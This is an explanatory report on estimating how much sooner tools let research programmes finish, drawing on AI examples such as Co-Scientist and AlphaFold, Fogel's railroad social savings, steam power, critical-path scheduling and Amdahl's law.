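# How much sooner did a tool let a research programme finish? Estimating time saved, from railroads to AI

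## What does it mean to say that a tool shortened a research programme?

When people say that a tool sped up research, they are comparing the date on which somebody reached a result, such as a working prototype or a published genome sequence, with the date on which somebody would have reached it without the tool. The second date is hypothetical, so people can only estimate it. Historians do this when they ask how much a machine mattered, economists when they value an invention, and scientists, mostly in passing, when they talk about their own work. Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will change the pace of research depend on the same kind of estimate.

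In this report, a *research programme* is organised work by one or more teams towards a result that can be dated. Its *finish date* is the date it reached a stated result. A *counterfactual* describes what would have happened if one stated thing had been different.

A typical claim comes from José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London, who had spent about ten years on a puzzle about drug-resistant bacteria. Their answer, then unpublished, was that genetic elements inside the bacteria pick up tails from different viruses and so move between species. Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist, a Google system that combines several language models, and 48 hours later its top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's. According to the BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*, the researchers said having the hypothesis at the start would have saved them years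 of work.

The time saved depends on what counts as the finish. Co-Scientist took 48 hours to produce a hypothesis and did no laboratory work, whereas the team's decade included several years spent proving it. If "several" means at least two, then a correct hypothesis on the first morning could have made a ten-year programme at most five times shorter, far below the ratio of about 1,800 between ten years and two days. Publication is another possible finish, and Horizons' *Large language models* reported that a pending patent delayed it. The journal *Cell* eventually published both the laboratory result and the AI test, according to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*.

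The tool saved no time here, because the team already had its answer. Levey, in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, explains that the scientists deliberately chose a solved question after realising that a new answer might take years to validate. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, say validation could take decades.

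It is also unclear what the comparison assumes was available ten years earlier. The researchers imagined having the hypothesis then, rather than the tool. In the mid-2010s, language models of this kind did not exist, and neither did some of the literature that Co-Scientist searched. Horizons reported that the team had also supplied its research question, introduction and reference list, so years of human work had gone into the prompt.

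The estimate of time saved also depends on who is assumed to lack the tool. If only one laboratory lacks it, that laboratory may lose a race to its rivals without much delaying the result for the world. If everyone lacks it, the whole field may slow down. This distinction matters more as access spreads, and Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) announced a release to individual researchers.

Finally, an estimate of time saved depends on the *next-best alternative*, which is what the researchers would have used or done had the tool not existed. This can be hard to name. Around 1960 the physiologist Denis Noble wanted to model the electrical activity of heart cells with equations, as Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had done for nerves eight years before. According to Archives of IT (2022), Noble first planned to use the laboratory's hand calculator, but gave that up after working out that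 a single calculation would take six months. Noble got night-time hours on a Ferranti Mercury, the only big mainframe in London, and had a model of cardiac rhythm about six months later, according to Computing's *Computer modelling the human heart*.

We can't estimate the time the Mercury saved by multiplying six months by the number of calculations, because Noble had already refused to do them by hand. Without the machine there might have been a cruder model, somebody else's model, or none for a long while. Hodgkin and Huxley did do their arithmetic by hand. The Physiological Society's *Hodgkin and Huxley's modelling of the action potential* puts the number of calculations at over a million and attributes to them the three years between the last experiments and publication. But analysing the data and deriving the equations probably took up part of that time, so three years is better read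 as an upper limit on what a computer could have saved them.

### Time saved, speed-up factor and labour saved

Once those choices are settled, we can calculate three quantities. *Time saved* is the finish date without the tool minus the actual finish date. The *speed-up factor* is the programme's duration without the tool divided by its duration with it. *Labour saved* is the person-years of work that the tool replaced.

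Suppose a programme took 10 years, and that in 1 of those years a tool did what would otherwise have taken 4. Suppose also that this step lay on the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, which sets the earliest finish date. Without the tool the programme would have lasted 10 − 1 + 4 = 13 years. So:

- time saved = 13 − 10 = 3 years
- speed-up factor = 13/10 = 1.3

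The tool made its own task 4 times faster and the whole programme 1.3 times faster. Both figures are correct, but press releases will tend to report the first. The programme's speedup factor also depends on its length, even when the number of years saved is the same. Saving 3 years gives a factor of 13/10 = 1.3 if the programme took 10 years with the tool, but only 33/30 = 1.1 if it took 30.

Labour is another separate count. If twenty people would have worked through the 4 years, and five people ran the tool for its 1 year, the tool saved 80 − 5 = 75 person-years. With twice the staff in both cases, it would have saved 150 person-years, but the finish date would be the same. If the step had instead had three years of *slack* (the length of time by which a step can slip without delaying the finish), the tool would have saved the same labour without making the programme finish any sooner.

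People constantly mix these up, and the biggest example concerns AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its developer, Google DeepMind, credits the AlphaFold database with saving "hundreds of millions" of research years. An earlier estimate was up to a billion, and VentureBeat's *A year ago, DeepMind's AlphaFold AI changed the shape of science* explains the calculation. Finding one structure by experiment can take a whole PhD, and AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million structures, which comes to a billion years at five years per PhD.

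The billion years can only be labour saved, since nobody would have waited that long for the results. Even as a measure of labour, the figure rests on the strange assumption that biologists without AlphaFold would have determined all 200 million structures at the bench. They would surely have left nearly all of them undetermined.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with a baseline of other structural biology. The AlphaFold group submitted experimentally determined structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher and published 2.5% more papers per researcher. These are estimates of *uplift*, the measured gain in a person's or team's output from using a tool. They are hard to reconcile with the billion-year figure, which depends on predictions replacing experiments, because the researchers using the predictions did more experiments.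 Uplift also doesn't measure how much sooner a programme finishes, since a laboratory can publish 2.5% more papers without reaching any particular result sooner.

### Rules for a usable counterfactual

Anyone can invent a history in which a tool is missing, but some of these histories are more useful than others. People who have thought about this mostly agree on a few rules.

A counterfactual should change as little as possible. For Noble, a small change would be that the computer engineers at University College London turned him down. That could easily have happened, and it leaves the rest of 1960 as it was. Removing electronic computers altogether is a far bigger change, because it requires a different history of electronics. Long chains of consequences are risky because a story with five steps, each with a 50% chance, has only about a 3% chance of happening as told. *On the Function and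 Nature of Historical Counterfactuals* (2024) argues that the main difficulty is tracking what follows from a change, and that scholars have exaggerated the problem of choosing the change itself.

An estimate of time saved should account for how people would have adapted without the tool. Noble, turned away in London, might have looked for a machine in another city, hired assistants to crank calculators, or simplified the equations. An estimate that assumes he would only have waited will overstate how much time the Mercury saved. The economic historian Robert Fogel allowed for a great deal of adaptation in his study of the United States without railroads. He added extra canals and, as National Review recounts, suggested that cars and trucks would have arrived sooner.

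Everything else in an imagined history must be able to hold true alongside the thing the historian changed. Philosophers call this condition *co-tenability*. Fogel's early trucks may not meet it, since Americans inventive enough to bring the combustion engine forward by decades would probably have built railroads too. The philosopher Jon Elster raised a similar objection in 1978. According to Weinryb's summary, reproduced in nLab's *Linear logic, Mozilla Rust?*, Fogel should have gone back to about 1830 and asked what would have had to happen for America to reach 1890 without railroads. The historian needs a branching point from which both the change and its supposed result can follow. A reply to Elster, *III. Counterfactuals and the new economic history* (1980), found little disagreement in principle between him and many of the economic historians being criticised.

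A counterfactual has to be compatible with the facts it holds fixed, a requirement called co-tenability. For research tools, this usually means supposing that the tool came later rather than that it never existed. If we remove the Mercury computer and every machine like it, but keep valve electronics and scientists with equations to solve, somebody would still build a computer before long, so the useful question is how much later that would have happened.

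These rules conflict, because the first is to keep the story short and every adaptation adds a step to it. No formula settles the trade-off, so estimators should at least state which adaptations they allow.

### A quarrel among historians of technology

Historians have argued over whether counterfactual analysis belongs in their field. Jack Brown's *Not the Eads Bridge*, which made the case for it in *Technology and Culture* in 2014, called it a tool that historians of business and technology "seldom wield". The journal's editor, Suzanne Moon, then invited three scholars to discuss the method online, according to Conecta Historia's *Call for Contributions* (2014).

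Brown's example was the 1867 competition between two projects to build a railroad bridge over the Mississippi at St. Louis. James Eads won with a risky design, and Lucius Boomer lost with a more conventional one. Brown's *constrained counterfactual* examines an alternative like Boomer's, which decision-makers actually considered and rejected. The plans, the names of the backers and the report of an engineering review survive, so researchers can check claims about the alternative against them.

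Brown (2014), in *A Different Counterfactual Perspective on the Eads Bridge*, then tried the looser kind, a *contingent counterfactual*, which also traces later consequences. Brown supposed that Boomer had won and had finished by January 1871, and followed the effects on the region's railways over three decades. In this scenario, which Brown labelled "mostly speculation", St. Louis would probably have had more competing lines, a second bridge by the mid-1880s, and rail congestion like Chicago's.

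Whether Eads's design saved time depends on what counts as the finish. His bridge opened in 1874. If the finish is a railway bridge at St. Louis, and Brown's supposed date is right, choosing Eads delayed it by about three years. But the design may well have brought forward the completion of a railway network that works as one system.

Lee Vinsel backed the method but thought Brown had drawn the wrong lesson from it. Brown thought the exercise showed how easily things could have gone otherwise. In *The Value of Counterfactual Analysis*, Vinsel (2014) replied that counterfactual analysis assumes this from the outset, so it is no great discovery at the end. Vinsel was interested in structure, meaning how a bridge, once built, shapes what people do around it. By 1888 an average of 1,390 rail cars crossed Eads's bridge each day. Boomer's single track could not have carried them, but Brown doubted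 that so much traffic would have appeared with only Boomer's bridge to serve it. The AlphaFold figure has the same flaw as judging Boomer's bridge by the traffic on Eads's, because it measures the alternative against a workload that exists only because the tool made the work easy.

In *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology* (2014), Eric Schatzberg accepted that historians need counterfactual reasoning, because saying that A caused B implies that without A there would have been no B. But he denied that there is any such thing as "counterfactual history". He considered long what-if narratives to be historical fiction, and the respectable part of the method to be what historians had been doing for decades when they studied paths that industries did not take.

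Schatzberg took the example from his own research. Metal became standard for high-performance military aircraft in the mid-1930s, and most histories treat wood as obsolete from then on. But a few engineers kept developing wooden aircraft with new synthetic glues, and moulded-plywood prototypes appeared by 1937. When aluminium ran short in the Second World War, the wooden de Havilland Mosquito became one of the war's most successful combat aircraft. The claim that air forces could have used far more wood is therefore based on an aircraft that was built and used in combat.

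The disagreement is partly about a label. All three want alternatives that left evidence behind, and that is a sound standard in research too, where it means naming the older instrument, rival method or shelved proposal and showing how well it worked. But estimating time saved also requires a second finish date, which means following the alternative through events that never happened. Brown thought this step speculative, and Schatzberg would leave it to novelists. An estimate that runs two years past the change is much more reliable than one that runs thirty.

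### Ways of estimating the missing date

Researchers have several ways to support an estimate of when the programme would have finished without the tool. Economists calculate the *social saving*, the extra cost of doing the same things without the technology, and estimate how much delay that cost represents. Others map a programme's steps to see whether the tool relieved a *bottleneck*, the step or input that limits the pace of the whole programme at a given time. The *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another, then indicates whether extra staff or money could have done the same job as the tool.

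Historians of science look at *parallel effort* (another team or method pursuing the same result at the same time) and *multiple discovery* (two or more people or teams reaching the same result independently). If a rival who did not need the tool was one year behind, the tool can have saved the world at most about a year. Investigators can compare finish dates directly when some programmes had the tool and similar ones lacked it. If a whole field adopted the tool at once, they can look for a break in the trend of the field's output, then try to rule out everything else that changed in the same years.

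## How do economists turn the value of a technology into a delay?

Economists usually start with the social saving, which is how much more people would have had to pay in a given year to do the same things without the technology. Dividing that sum by national income shows how much poorer the country would have been that year. If we assume a growth rate, we can then estimate how many years behind the country would have been.

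Robert Fogel gave the method its name and modern form in the early 1960s, but the idea is older. Fogel (1979), in *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy*, credits the Prussian statistician Ernst Engel with a similar calculation for German railroads in 1880. The formula is:

social saving = (old unit cost − new unit cost) × quantity actually used

*Social savings* (Leunig, 2010) gives the example of a million people paying $8 each for something that would have cost them $10 without the innovation. The social saving is $2 million, or 2% of a national income of $100 million. Historians rarely know what things cost to produce, so they nearly always use prices, which is only safe if competition kept prices close to costs.

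Fogel argued that how widely a technology is used is a poor measure of its value, because even a universal technology can be worth very little. If railroads had been slightly cheaper than canals and otherwise identical, every shipper would have switched to them and gained almost nothing. Albert Fishlow, who studied American railroads at the same time as Fogel, found that the busy trunk lines accounted for only 8% of the total saving, because they tended to follow routes that already had good canals.

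### Why the social saving is usually too high

The formula can overstate the saving because it uses the quantity bought at the new, lower price. Suppose a new instrument cuts the cost of a laboratory test from $100 to $10, and a laboratory with $10,000 to spend runs 1,000 tests. The formula gives a social saving of $90 × 1,000 = $90,000, nine times the laboratory's budget. But at the old price the laboratory would have run only 100 tests and skipped the other 900, none of which was worth $100 to it.

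Economists prefer to measure the gain in *consumer surplus*, the difference between what something is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. For a laboratory that would spend $10,000 on tests whatever the price per test, the gain is $10,000 × ln(10), or about $23,000, which is 26% of the social saving.

A buyer like this has a *price elasticity of demand* of −1, meaning that a 1% rise in price cuts the quantity bought by about 1%. Leunig calculates how far the social saving overstates the true gain in consumer surplus at this elasticity. The true gain is 95% of the social saving after a 10% fall in price, 69% if the price halves, and 40% if it falls to a fifth of its original level. The overstatement is larger when demand is more responsive to price. After a 75% fall in price, the true gain is 46% of the social saving at an elasticity of −1 and 25% at an elasticity of −2.

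The social saving equals the gain to the people who use a technology only if they would have bought exactly the same amount at the old price. Otherwise, for any ordinary good, it overstates that gain. It is least accurate for inventions that cut prices the most and create most of their own demand. James Foreman-Peck estimated that rail travel in England and Wales in 1865 cost at most an eighth as much as travel by stagecoach, and that demand had an elasticity of −1.3. On those figures, the social saving is 4.5 times the true gain.

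This correction is easy to forget. Leunig calculates that Ford's production line had a social saving of about 1% of American output by 1916, and describes the data as unambiguous. The calculation multiplies the fall in the price of a Model T since 1909 by the 577,036 cars Ford sold. But far fewer people would have bought a Model T at the 1909 price, which was over three times as high after inflation. With a price elasticity of demand of −1, Leunig's own formula gives a gain roughly half as large.

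The claim that AlphaFold saved a billion research years is also an estimate of social saving, measured in years of PhD work instead of dollars, and it is too high for the same reason.

### Fogel's railroads

How much the railroads saved depends mostly on what shippers would have used instead. Fogel found that if wagons had been the only alternative, the social saving in 1890 would have exceeded a third of national income. But Americans could also use rivers, lakes and canals, which were cheap, so the railroads saved less than that. Estimates for Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals, run from about 20% to 40% of national income. Russia, Colombia and China don't fit the pattern as well, with estimates all below 5%. The estimates also come from different historians, who made different assumptions.

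Fogel began with farm products and divided their journey into two legs. The longer leg ran from markets in the Midwest to the East and South. According to Lance Davis, who reviewed Fogel's book, Fogel looked at wheat, corn, beef and pork on a sample of 30 of the 825 possible routes between pairs of cities. Water freight rates were low but did not cover every cost of shipping by water, so Fogel added the costs of lost cargoes, extra loading and unloading, slow delivery, canals freezing in winter, and construction not covered by the rates. The saving on this leg came to 0.6% of gross national product (GNP), a measure of national income.

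The short leg, from the farm to the local market, mattered more. Here railroads had mainly spared farmers long and very expensive journeys by wagon. Fogel made two estimates:

- The *alpha* estimate keeps every shipment of 1890 and prices it by wagon and water. It came to 2.8% of GNP.
- The *beta* estimate allows some farms to disappear. Certain land was worth farming only because a railroad ran nearby, and carting its crops to a distant river would have cost more than the crops were worth. So Fogel counted the lost value of that land instead of the imaginary wagon bill. This came to 2.1%.

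Both figures still depend on the assumption that nobody would have built anything to replace the railroads. Fogel therefore used topographical maps to propose 37 new canals totalling 5,000 miles. He also assumed better country roads. With these additions, the alpha estimate for the short leg fell to 1.2% and the beta estimate to 1.0%.

The economic historian Paul David calculated that, on Fogel's figures, the canals would have returned more than 50% a year to society, which suggests that somebody would have tried to dig them. But the owners might have received little of that return. Fogel reports that state and private canals earned only 1.3% of their construction cost in 1889, when they were competing with railroads, so governments might have had to pay for new ones. Doubling Fogel's estimate of the construction costs would raise the saving on all farm products only from 1.8% to 1.9% of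 GNP.

Finally, Fogel extended the results, rather crudely, to other kinds of freight. Even with the alpha method, which gives the larger estimate, the total was no more than 4.7% of GNP in 1890. He needed an upper bound because he was trying to show that railroads were not indispensable. But Fishlow's figure was about twice as high, and Fogel's total leaves out passengers. In *Time is Money*, Leunig estimates that the saving to British passengers was worth 14% of national income in 1912, mostly because they saved time. Part of that time was leisure, which people value but national income does not include, so we can't convert the whole 14% into a delay in income.

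### From a saving to a delay

Suppose that without the technology national income would have been lower by a share *s*, but would have grown at the same annual rate *g*. To reach the level that the real economy had already reached, it would need to grow for *d* more years, where (1 − *s*)e^(*gd*) = 1. Solving for *d* gives:

delay = −ln(1 − *s*)/*g*

For small savings this is close to *s*/*g*, so a technology worth 4% of income in an economy that grows by 2% a year is worth about two years of growth. Fogel's upper limit of 4.7% gives a delay of 2.4 years if growth is 2% and 1.2 years if growth is 4%. The delay depends as much on the choice of growth rate as on the saving. In a country with a growing population, income per head grows more slowly than total income, so the same percentage loss delays income per head by longer than it delays total income.

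People often quote Fogel's result as a delay of only three months. In Davis's version, Americans without railroads would have reached the income per head of 1 January 1890 by 31 March that year. Davis does not state the saving or the growth rate behind those dates, but if the saving was 4.7%, the economy would have had to grow by almost 20% a year to catch up in three months, which is absurd.

In Fogel's estimate, the often-quoted delay of three months is plausible for either leg alone of the journey made by farm products. The 0.6% saving on the long leg gives three months if growth is about 2.5%, and the 1.0% saving on the short leg gives three months if growth is about 4%. For both legs together, with the new canals and better roads in place, the delay is between 5 and 11 months. For all freight, the upper limit is five to ten times the quoted figure.

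### Steam engines

In 1978 Nick von Tunzelmann applied the method to Britain's stationary steam engines, which pumped out mines and drove machinery. He estimated that replacing all of them with water and wind power in 1800 would have cost about 0.2% of national income. James Watt's improvements to earlier engines accounted for roughly half of that.

British output grew by about 1.7% a year between 1780 and 1831, according to Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*. At that rate, 0.2% of income is equivalent to a six-week delay, and Watt's share of it is three weeks. Bruland and Smith (2013), in *Assessing the role of steam power in the first industrial revolution*, explain that this result was awkward because a long line of historians, going back to Arnold Toynbee in the 1880s, had treated the steam engine as a main cause of British industrial growth.

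Von Tunzelmann's figure is for a very early date, 1800, when British steam engines supplied about 35,000 horsepower and water wheels about 120,000. He also relied on a count of 1,330 engines erected during the eighteenth century, which later researchers raised to about 2,500. If the saving rises in proportion, the delay is still under three months.

Crafts extended the estimates to 1910 and found larger savings: 0.3% of output for 1830–50, 1.2% for 1850–70 and 1.8% for 1870–1910. Crafts compared newer steam engines with older ones, not with water wheels. In 1910, for example, a horsepower of steam cost £4.0 a year, against £7.9 in 1870 at the same prices, and Crafts multiplied the difference by the 9.7 million horsepower in use. With growth of 2.4% a year, the 1.2% saving for 1850–70 becomes a delay of six months. That is how much later Britain would have reached its 1870 income if steam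 engines had stopped improving in 1850. Having no steam engines at all would have caused a much longer delay, which this estimate does not measure.

Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, argues that the whole approach is wrong for steam because often nothing could have replaced it. From 1875, four steam pumping stations with a combined 2,528 horsepower moved London's sewage out of the city. A better-than-average water wheel supplied 40 horsepower, so engineers would have needed more than 60 such wheels along the sewers. Bottomley doubts that the small rivers there offered even one suitable site.

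Small projects could have the same problem. In 1858 the Suffolk market town of Bury St Edmunds asked for advice on its water supply and was told that raising water with river power was "utterly impossible". The engine it bought the next year produced only about 8 horsepower. Horses could perhaps have done that job, but they couldn't have done the heavier job of pumping away the town's sewage. In cases like these, there is no old unit cost to put into the formula.

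Bottomley also thinks historians have badly undercounted steam engines. He compiled a census of engines in Suffolk and found about 5,200 horsepower in use in 1870, nearly three times what the government's factory survey recorded. When he extended the results to the United Kingdom, he got a total capacity 60% above the standard estimate.

This is strong evidence against the idea that steam remained easy to replace throughout the nineteenth century, but much weaker evidence against the figure for 1800. Suffolk had no steam engines in the eighteenth century and only 16 on record by 1837, and Bottomley's examples of irreplaceable engines come from later decades. A defender of the social saving could also argue that, without steam, fewer people would have crowded into places that needed so much pumping. That may be true, but the loss would then be a different pattern of towns and industry, which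 a comparison of power costs can't measure. Such a comparison also leaves out the value of longer lives. Bottomley cites an estimate that spending on water and sewerage explains up to 60% of the fall in English urban mortality between 1861 and 1900, and national income does not count the extra years that people lived.

### Scale, competition and the missing history

The social saving is an upper bound on what the users of a technology gain directly, but David argued in 1969 that other people may gain much more. Cheap transport lets a factory sell to distant customers and so grow, and in some industries larger factories have lower costs. A calculation of freight bills misses these gains. David suggested that the full benefit could be ten times the social saving. For Fogel's railroads that would be 47% of output, or a delay of 16 years even with growth of 4% a year.

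Leunig accepts the principle but points out that David named no industries where this happened. He suggests the Sears mail-order business as a possible example. Its catalogue ran to 786 pages by 1897, and the business could hardly have operated on that scale by canal boat. But Crafts and a colleague found that a related effect, the gains firms make by locating close to each other, was small in Britain in 1911 because British canals had already been good enough. The tenfold figure is best treated as a guess.

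Another dispute concerns what canal and river operators would have charged without trains to undercut them. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad redux*, the economist Thomas Holmes criticised Fogel for assuming that water transport would have stayed competitive, when the operators might have charged more. Fogel had considered monopoly pricing long before, in *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy*, and argued that it mainly moves money from shippers to canal owners, so the country loses little. He was right about the transfer, but high prices also prevent some shipments.

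Jon Elster's demand for a believable point, around 1830, at which history could have branched away from railroads is a bigger problem for estimating the delay than for estimating the saving. Fogel didn't need an alternative history to estimate the saving on freight in 1890, because he only had to work out what that year's shipments would have cost by water. That calculation is meaningful even if no believable chain of events leads to an 1890 with the same farms and cities but no trains.

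To calculate a delay, however, we subtract 4.7% from the income of 1890 and treat the rest as the income of a country that had gone sixty years without railroads. Such a country might also have invested less, attracted fewer immigrants or built much better steamboats. The loss of investment would probably have been small, because railroads saved less each year before 1890, when there was less track, and so people without them would have had almost as much income to invest. But this argument does not cover immigration, which makes an enormous difference.

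### What market access adds

Economists have since redone Fogel's calculation using digital maps and county records that he lacked. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, gave each American county a score for *market access*, which rises when trade with other counties, especially populous ones, becomes cheaper. They worked out the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties by rail, water and wagon. Then they compared changes in market access between 1870 and 1890 with changes in the value of farmland, and found that a 1% rise in access went with a rise of about 1.1% in land value.

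Measuring market access has a big advantage over comparing counties that got a railroad with counties that didn't, because it captures the effects of new track on neighbouring and competing counties. It also partly avoids the problem that companies built railroads where they expected growth, because a county's market access changes even when the new track is hundreds of miles away.

Donaldson and Hornbeck then removed all the railroads from their 1890 map and estimated that farmland would lose 63.5% of its value, equivalent to 3.4% of GNP each year. The published version of the paper lowered the GNP figure to 3.2%. Fogel's comparable figure for agriculture, before allowing for any new canals, was 2.7%, so his total was close to theirs.

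Fogel's estimate for canals was less accurate. He thought they would offset 30% of the loss on the short leg, whereas Donaldson and Hornbeck found that they would offset only 13% of the total loss. A few long canals bring many areas within 40 miles of water, but they can't match a dense rail network with a station close to most farms. Donaldson and Hornbeck also quantified Holmes's concern about competition. They found that higher water freight rates would have made the loss 22% larger, which adds almost five months to the delay if growth is 2%.

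The total value of farmland limits how large an estimate this approach can give, since losing every acre would have cost only 5.35% of GNP a year. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) looked at manufacturing instead and found much larger gains. On average, manufacturers spent 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of goods they sold. If output rises in proportion to inputs, another 80 cents of inputs would have produced another dollar of goods. Factories were therefore smaller than they should have been, perhaps because they couldn't borrow enough or because they charged high markups. Railroads led them to expand, which created value beyond the savings on freight.

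Here the social saving is no longer an upper bound. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that, with the population unchanged, removing the railroads would have reduced output in 1890 by 5.5% through this channel alone. Adding Fogel's 2.7% for the direct cost of transport brings the total to 8.2%. This supports David's general point that the gains spread well beyond shippers, though the mechanism is different, since Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume that larger factories are no more efficient than small ones.

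They also considered a country that attracted fewer people, with the population shrinking until the remaining workers were as well off as they really were in 1890. The loss would then have been 27%. Fogel's canals would hardly have reduced that loss. *Amplified Gains from Transportation* (Hornbeck 2025) puts it at 24% even with the canals in place.

The delays below treat each loss as a share of national income.

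| What replaces the railroads in 1890 | Loss | Delay at 2% growth | Delay at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagons only (Fogel) | over 33% | over 20 years | over 10 years |
| Existing waterways, new canals and better roads, farm products only (Fogel) | 1.8% | 11 months | 5 months |
| Waterways, all freight, upper limit (Fogel) | 4.7% | 2.4 years | 1.2 years |
| Existing waterways, effect on farmland (Donaldson and Hornbeck) | 3.2% | 1.6 years | 10 months |
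| Existing waterways, same population (Hornbeck and Rotemberg) | 8.2% | 4.3 years | 2.1 years |
| Existing waterways, smaller population (Hornbeck and Rotemberg) | 27% | 16 years | 8 years |

The last row describes a smaller country whose workers are assumed to be no worse off than the real ones. Total output would therefore have arrived 8 to 16 years late, but workers' living standards would not have been delayed. Anyone who quotes a delay from this literature should say whether it refers to the size of the economy or to living standards.

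The fixed-population estimate of 8.2% is probably the most useful figure for what the railroads were worth to Americans in 1890. It includes gains that Fogel missed and doesn't depend on how many immigrants would have stayed away without railroads. It implies a delay of a few years, which is much longer than three months but much shorter than you would expect if railroads had made the American economy, as people used to think.

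### Pricing the next-best route in research

For a research tool, we can similarly ask how much the same result would have cost with the next-best method, and whether researchers would have used that method.

For a research programme, the delay depends on the budget rather than the growth rate, because the programme isn't waiting for national income to catch up. Suppose a laboratory can spend $10,000 a year on tests, and a new instrument lets it run 1,000 of them in a year. At the old price of $100 each, those tests would have cost $100,000, or ten years of its budget. If the result needs all 1,000 tests, perhaps because it is a complete survey, the instrument saved nine years.

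But a funder who badly wanted the survey could have paid the extra $90,000, and if the laboratory had room to run the tests side by side, this would have avoided most of the nine-year delay. Or 100 well-chosen tests might have been enough to reach the result, in which case the instrument may have saved no time, despite a social saving of $90,000.

The laboratory might also have decided that the slow route was too demanding to take at all, as Denis Noble did when he refused to do his heart calculations by hand. Noble could use a computer instead. Without one, we could infer very little about the finish date from the length of the slow route, because the date would depend on when the work became less demanding or when somebody more determined took it on.

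Here too, it helps if somebody seriously considered the alternative at the time. In 1851, years before they bought an engine, officials in Bury St Edmunds considered using horses to pump water, and the records of their inquiries survive. For a laboratory, the equivalent would be a grant application that estimates the cost of the older method.

Finally, a tool can attract people to a field, much as railroads attracted immigrants to the United States. Without the tool, some of the scientists who used it would have worked on other problems. An estimate that assumes they would all have done the same work by the old method underestimates the delay in their own field and omits whatever they would have discovered elsewhere.

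## Why does a much faster tool often save little time?

A tool can cut years off one task and bring the finish date forward by only a few months, because the programme can't finish until its other tasks are done. Suppose a team is building a new instrument. The design needs a calculation that takes 4 years by hand or 1 year with a machine. Meanwhile, other people develop the materials, which takes 3 years. Assembly and testing take 2 more years and can't begin until the calculation and the materials are both ready.

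By hand, the calculation ends in year 4 and the programme in year 6. With the machine, the calculation ends in year 1, but the materials aren't ready until year 3, so the programme ends in year 5. The machine saves 3 years on the calculation but only 1 year on the programme.

The other 2 years are slack, since the calculation could now start 2 years late without delaying anybody. A much slower machine that needed 3 years would also have brought the finish forward by one year, and an instant one would have brought it forward no further. If the materials had taken 4 years instead of 3, no machine would have saved any time.

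### Slack in real projects

Kelley and Walker's *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959) described how they turned this arithmetic into a method for the chemical company DuPont. For each job in a project, a computer calculated the earliest date the job could start and the latest date it could end without delaying the project. A job that needed all the time between those two dates was critical.

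They tried the method on the construction of a $10 million chemical plant and found that only about 10% of the jobs were critical. Of 156 deliveries and design steps that could have held up the work, seven were critical, and DuPont's ordinary schedulers had missed three of those seven. So a tool that sped up one randomly chosen job would have had about a 10% chance of shortening the project. The odds are probably better in research, where a small team often does one thing after another and has little slack.

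Shortening the critical path also makes other paths critical, as Walker told a questioner when they presented the paper. In the example above, once the calculation takes less than 3 years, the team can finish sooner only by speeding up the materials or the assembly.

DuPont's Louisville plant used the method to plan shutdowns for overhauling equipment. The average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93, which Kelley and Walker attributed mainly to better analysis of the order of work. These are the inventors' own figures, with no comparison group, but they suggest that a planning tool can shorten a project by a quarter without making any single job faster.

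Charts of this kind may not show a shortage of people. In one case the schedule required 27 mechanics at once when only 8 were available, and accounting for the shortage lengthened the critical path by about 20%. Where steps share staff, a tool can shorten a programme even if it speeds up a step with plenty of slack, because the people it frees can work on a critical step.

Another difficulty in research is that nobody knows in advance how long the steps will take. The US Navy's method for planning its Polaris missile, called PERT, therefore asked for three estimates of each step. IBM's *PERT ... a dynamic project planning & control method* combines them by adding the optimistic time, four times the most likely time and the pessimistic time, then dividing by six. In one of its examples, the most likely time is 4 weeks, but the average is 7.2 weeks because the pessimistic estimate is 26.

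Averages can mislead here too. Suppose the materials in the example are equally likely to take 1 year or 5, for an average of 3. The machine saves 3 years if they take 1 year and nothing if they take 5, so the average saving is 1.5 years, compared with 1 year when the materials always take 3. Someone forecasting a tool's effect should therefore average the savings across the possible times, but a historian can use the time the materials actually took.

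### Steps done in sequence

If one team does every step in order, there is no slack and every month the tool saves brings the finish a month closer. The limit is then how much of the work the tool speeds up. Let *p* be the share of the original programme that the tool accelerates, and *s* the number of times faster that part becomes. The rest of the work, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, so:

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

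Under Amdahl's law, the work a tool doesn't speed up limits how much time it can save. Suppose a programme takes 10 years, half of it spent calculating by hand, and a machine calculates ten times faster. The calculation then takes 6 months instead of 5 years, and the programme takes 5.5 years, a speed-up of 1.82. A machine a hundred times faster than hand calculation would save only about five months more. However fast the machine, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the original time spent calculating, so the limit here is 2.

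The law is named after Gene Amdahl, an IBM computer designer who argued against building computers from many parallel processors. Amdahl (1967) reported that 40% of the instructions in typical programs moved and organised data, which a computer apparently had to do in sequence. A specialised machine might halve that share, but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Parallel processors could therefore make a computer at most five to seven times faster.

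A tool's effect looks even smaller when it speeds up a minor part of the work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives a hypothetical example from chip design, in which engineers spend 20% of their time producing a design and AI makes that step 20 times faster. The whole job becomes 1.235 times faster. Even if producing the design took no time, the job would be only 1.25 times faster.

Real figures for *p* are scarce. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) surveyed 31 PhD students who research computer systems and found that they spent 21.5% of their time designing algorithms and 20.1% evaluating them. Making only the design work ten times faster would speed up their research by a factor of 1.24. Making both stages ten times faster would speed it up by a factor of 1.6, and even if both stages took no time, the factor would be 1.7.

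Historians can easily put the wrong share into Amdahl's formula. *p* is the share of the programme's duration that the step would have taken without the tool, but the surviving records usually describe the programme with it. If the step took a share *q* of the actual programme, the speed-up is 1 − *q* + *qs*. For the earlier ten-year programme, in which a tool did four years' work in one, *q* is 0.1 and the speed-up is 1.3, as before. Using 0.1 as *p* in Amdahl's formula would wrongly give 1.08.

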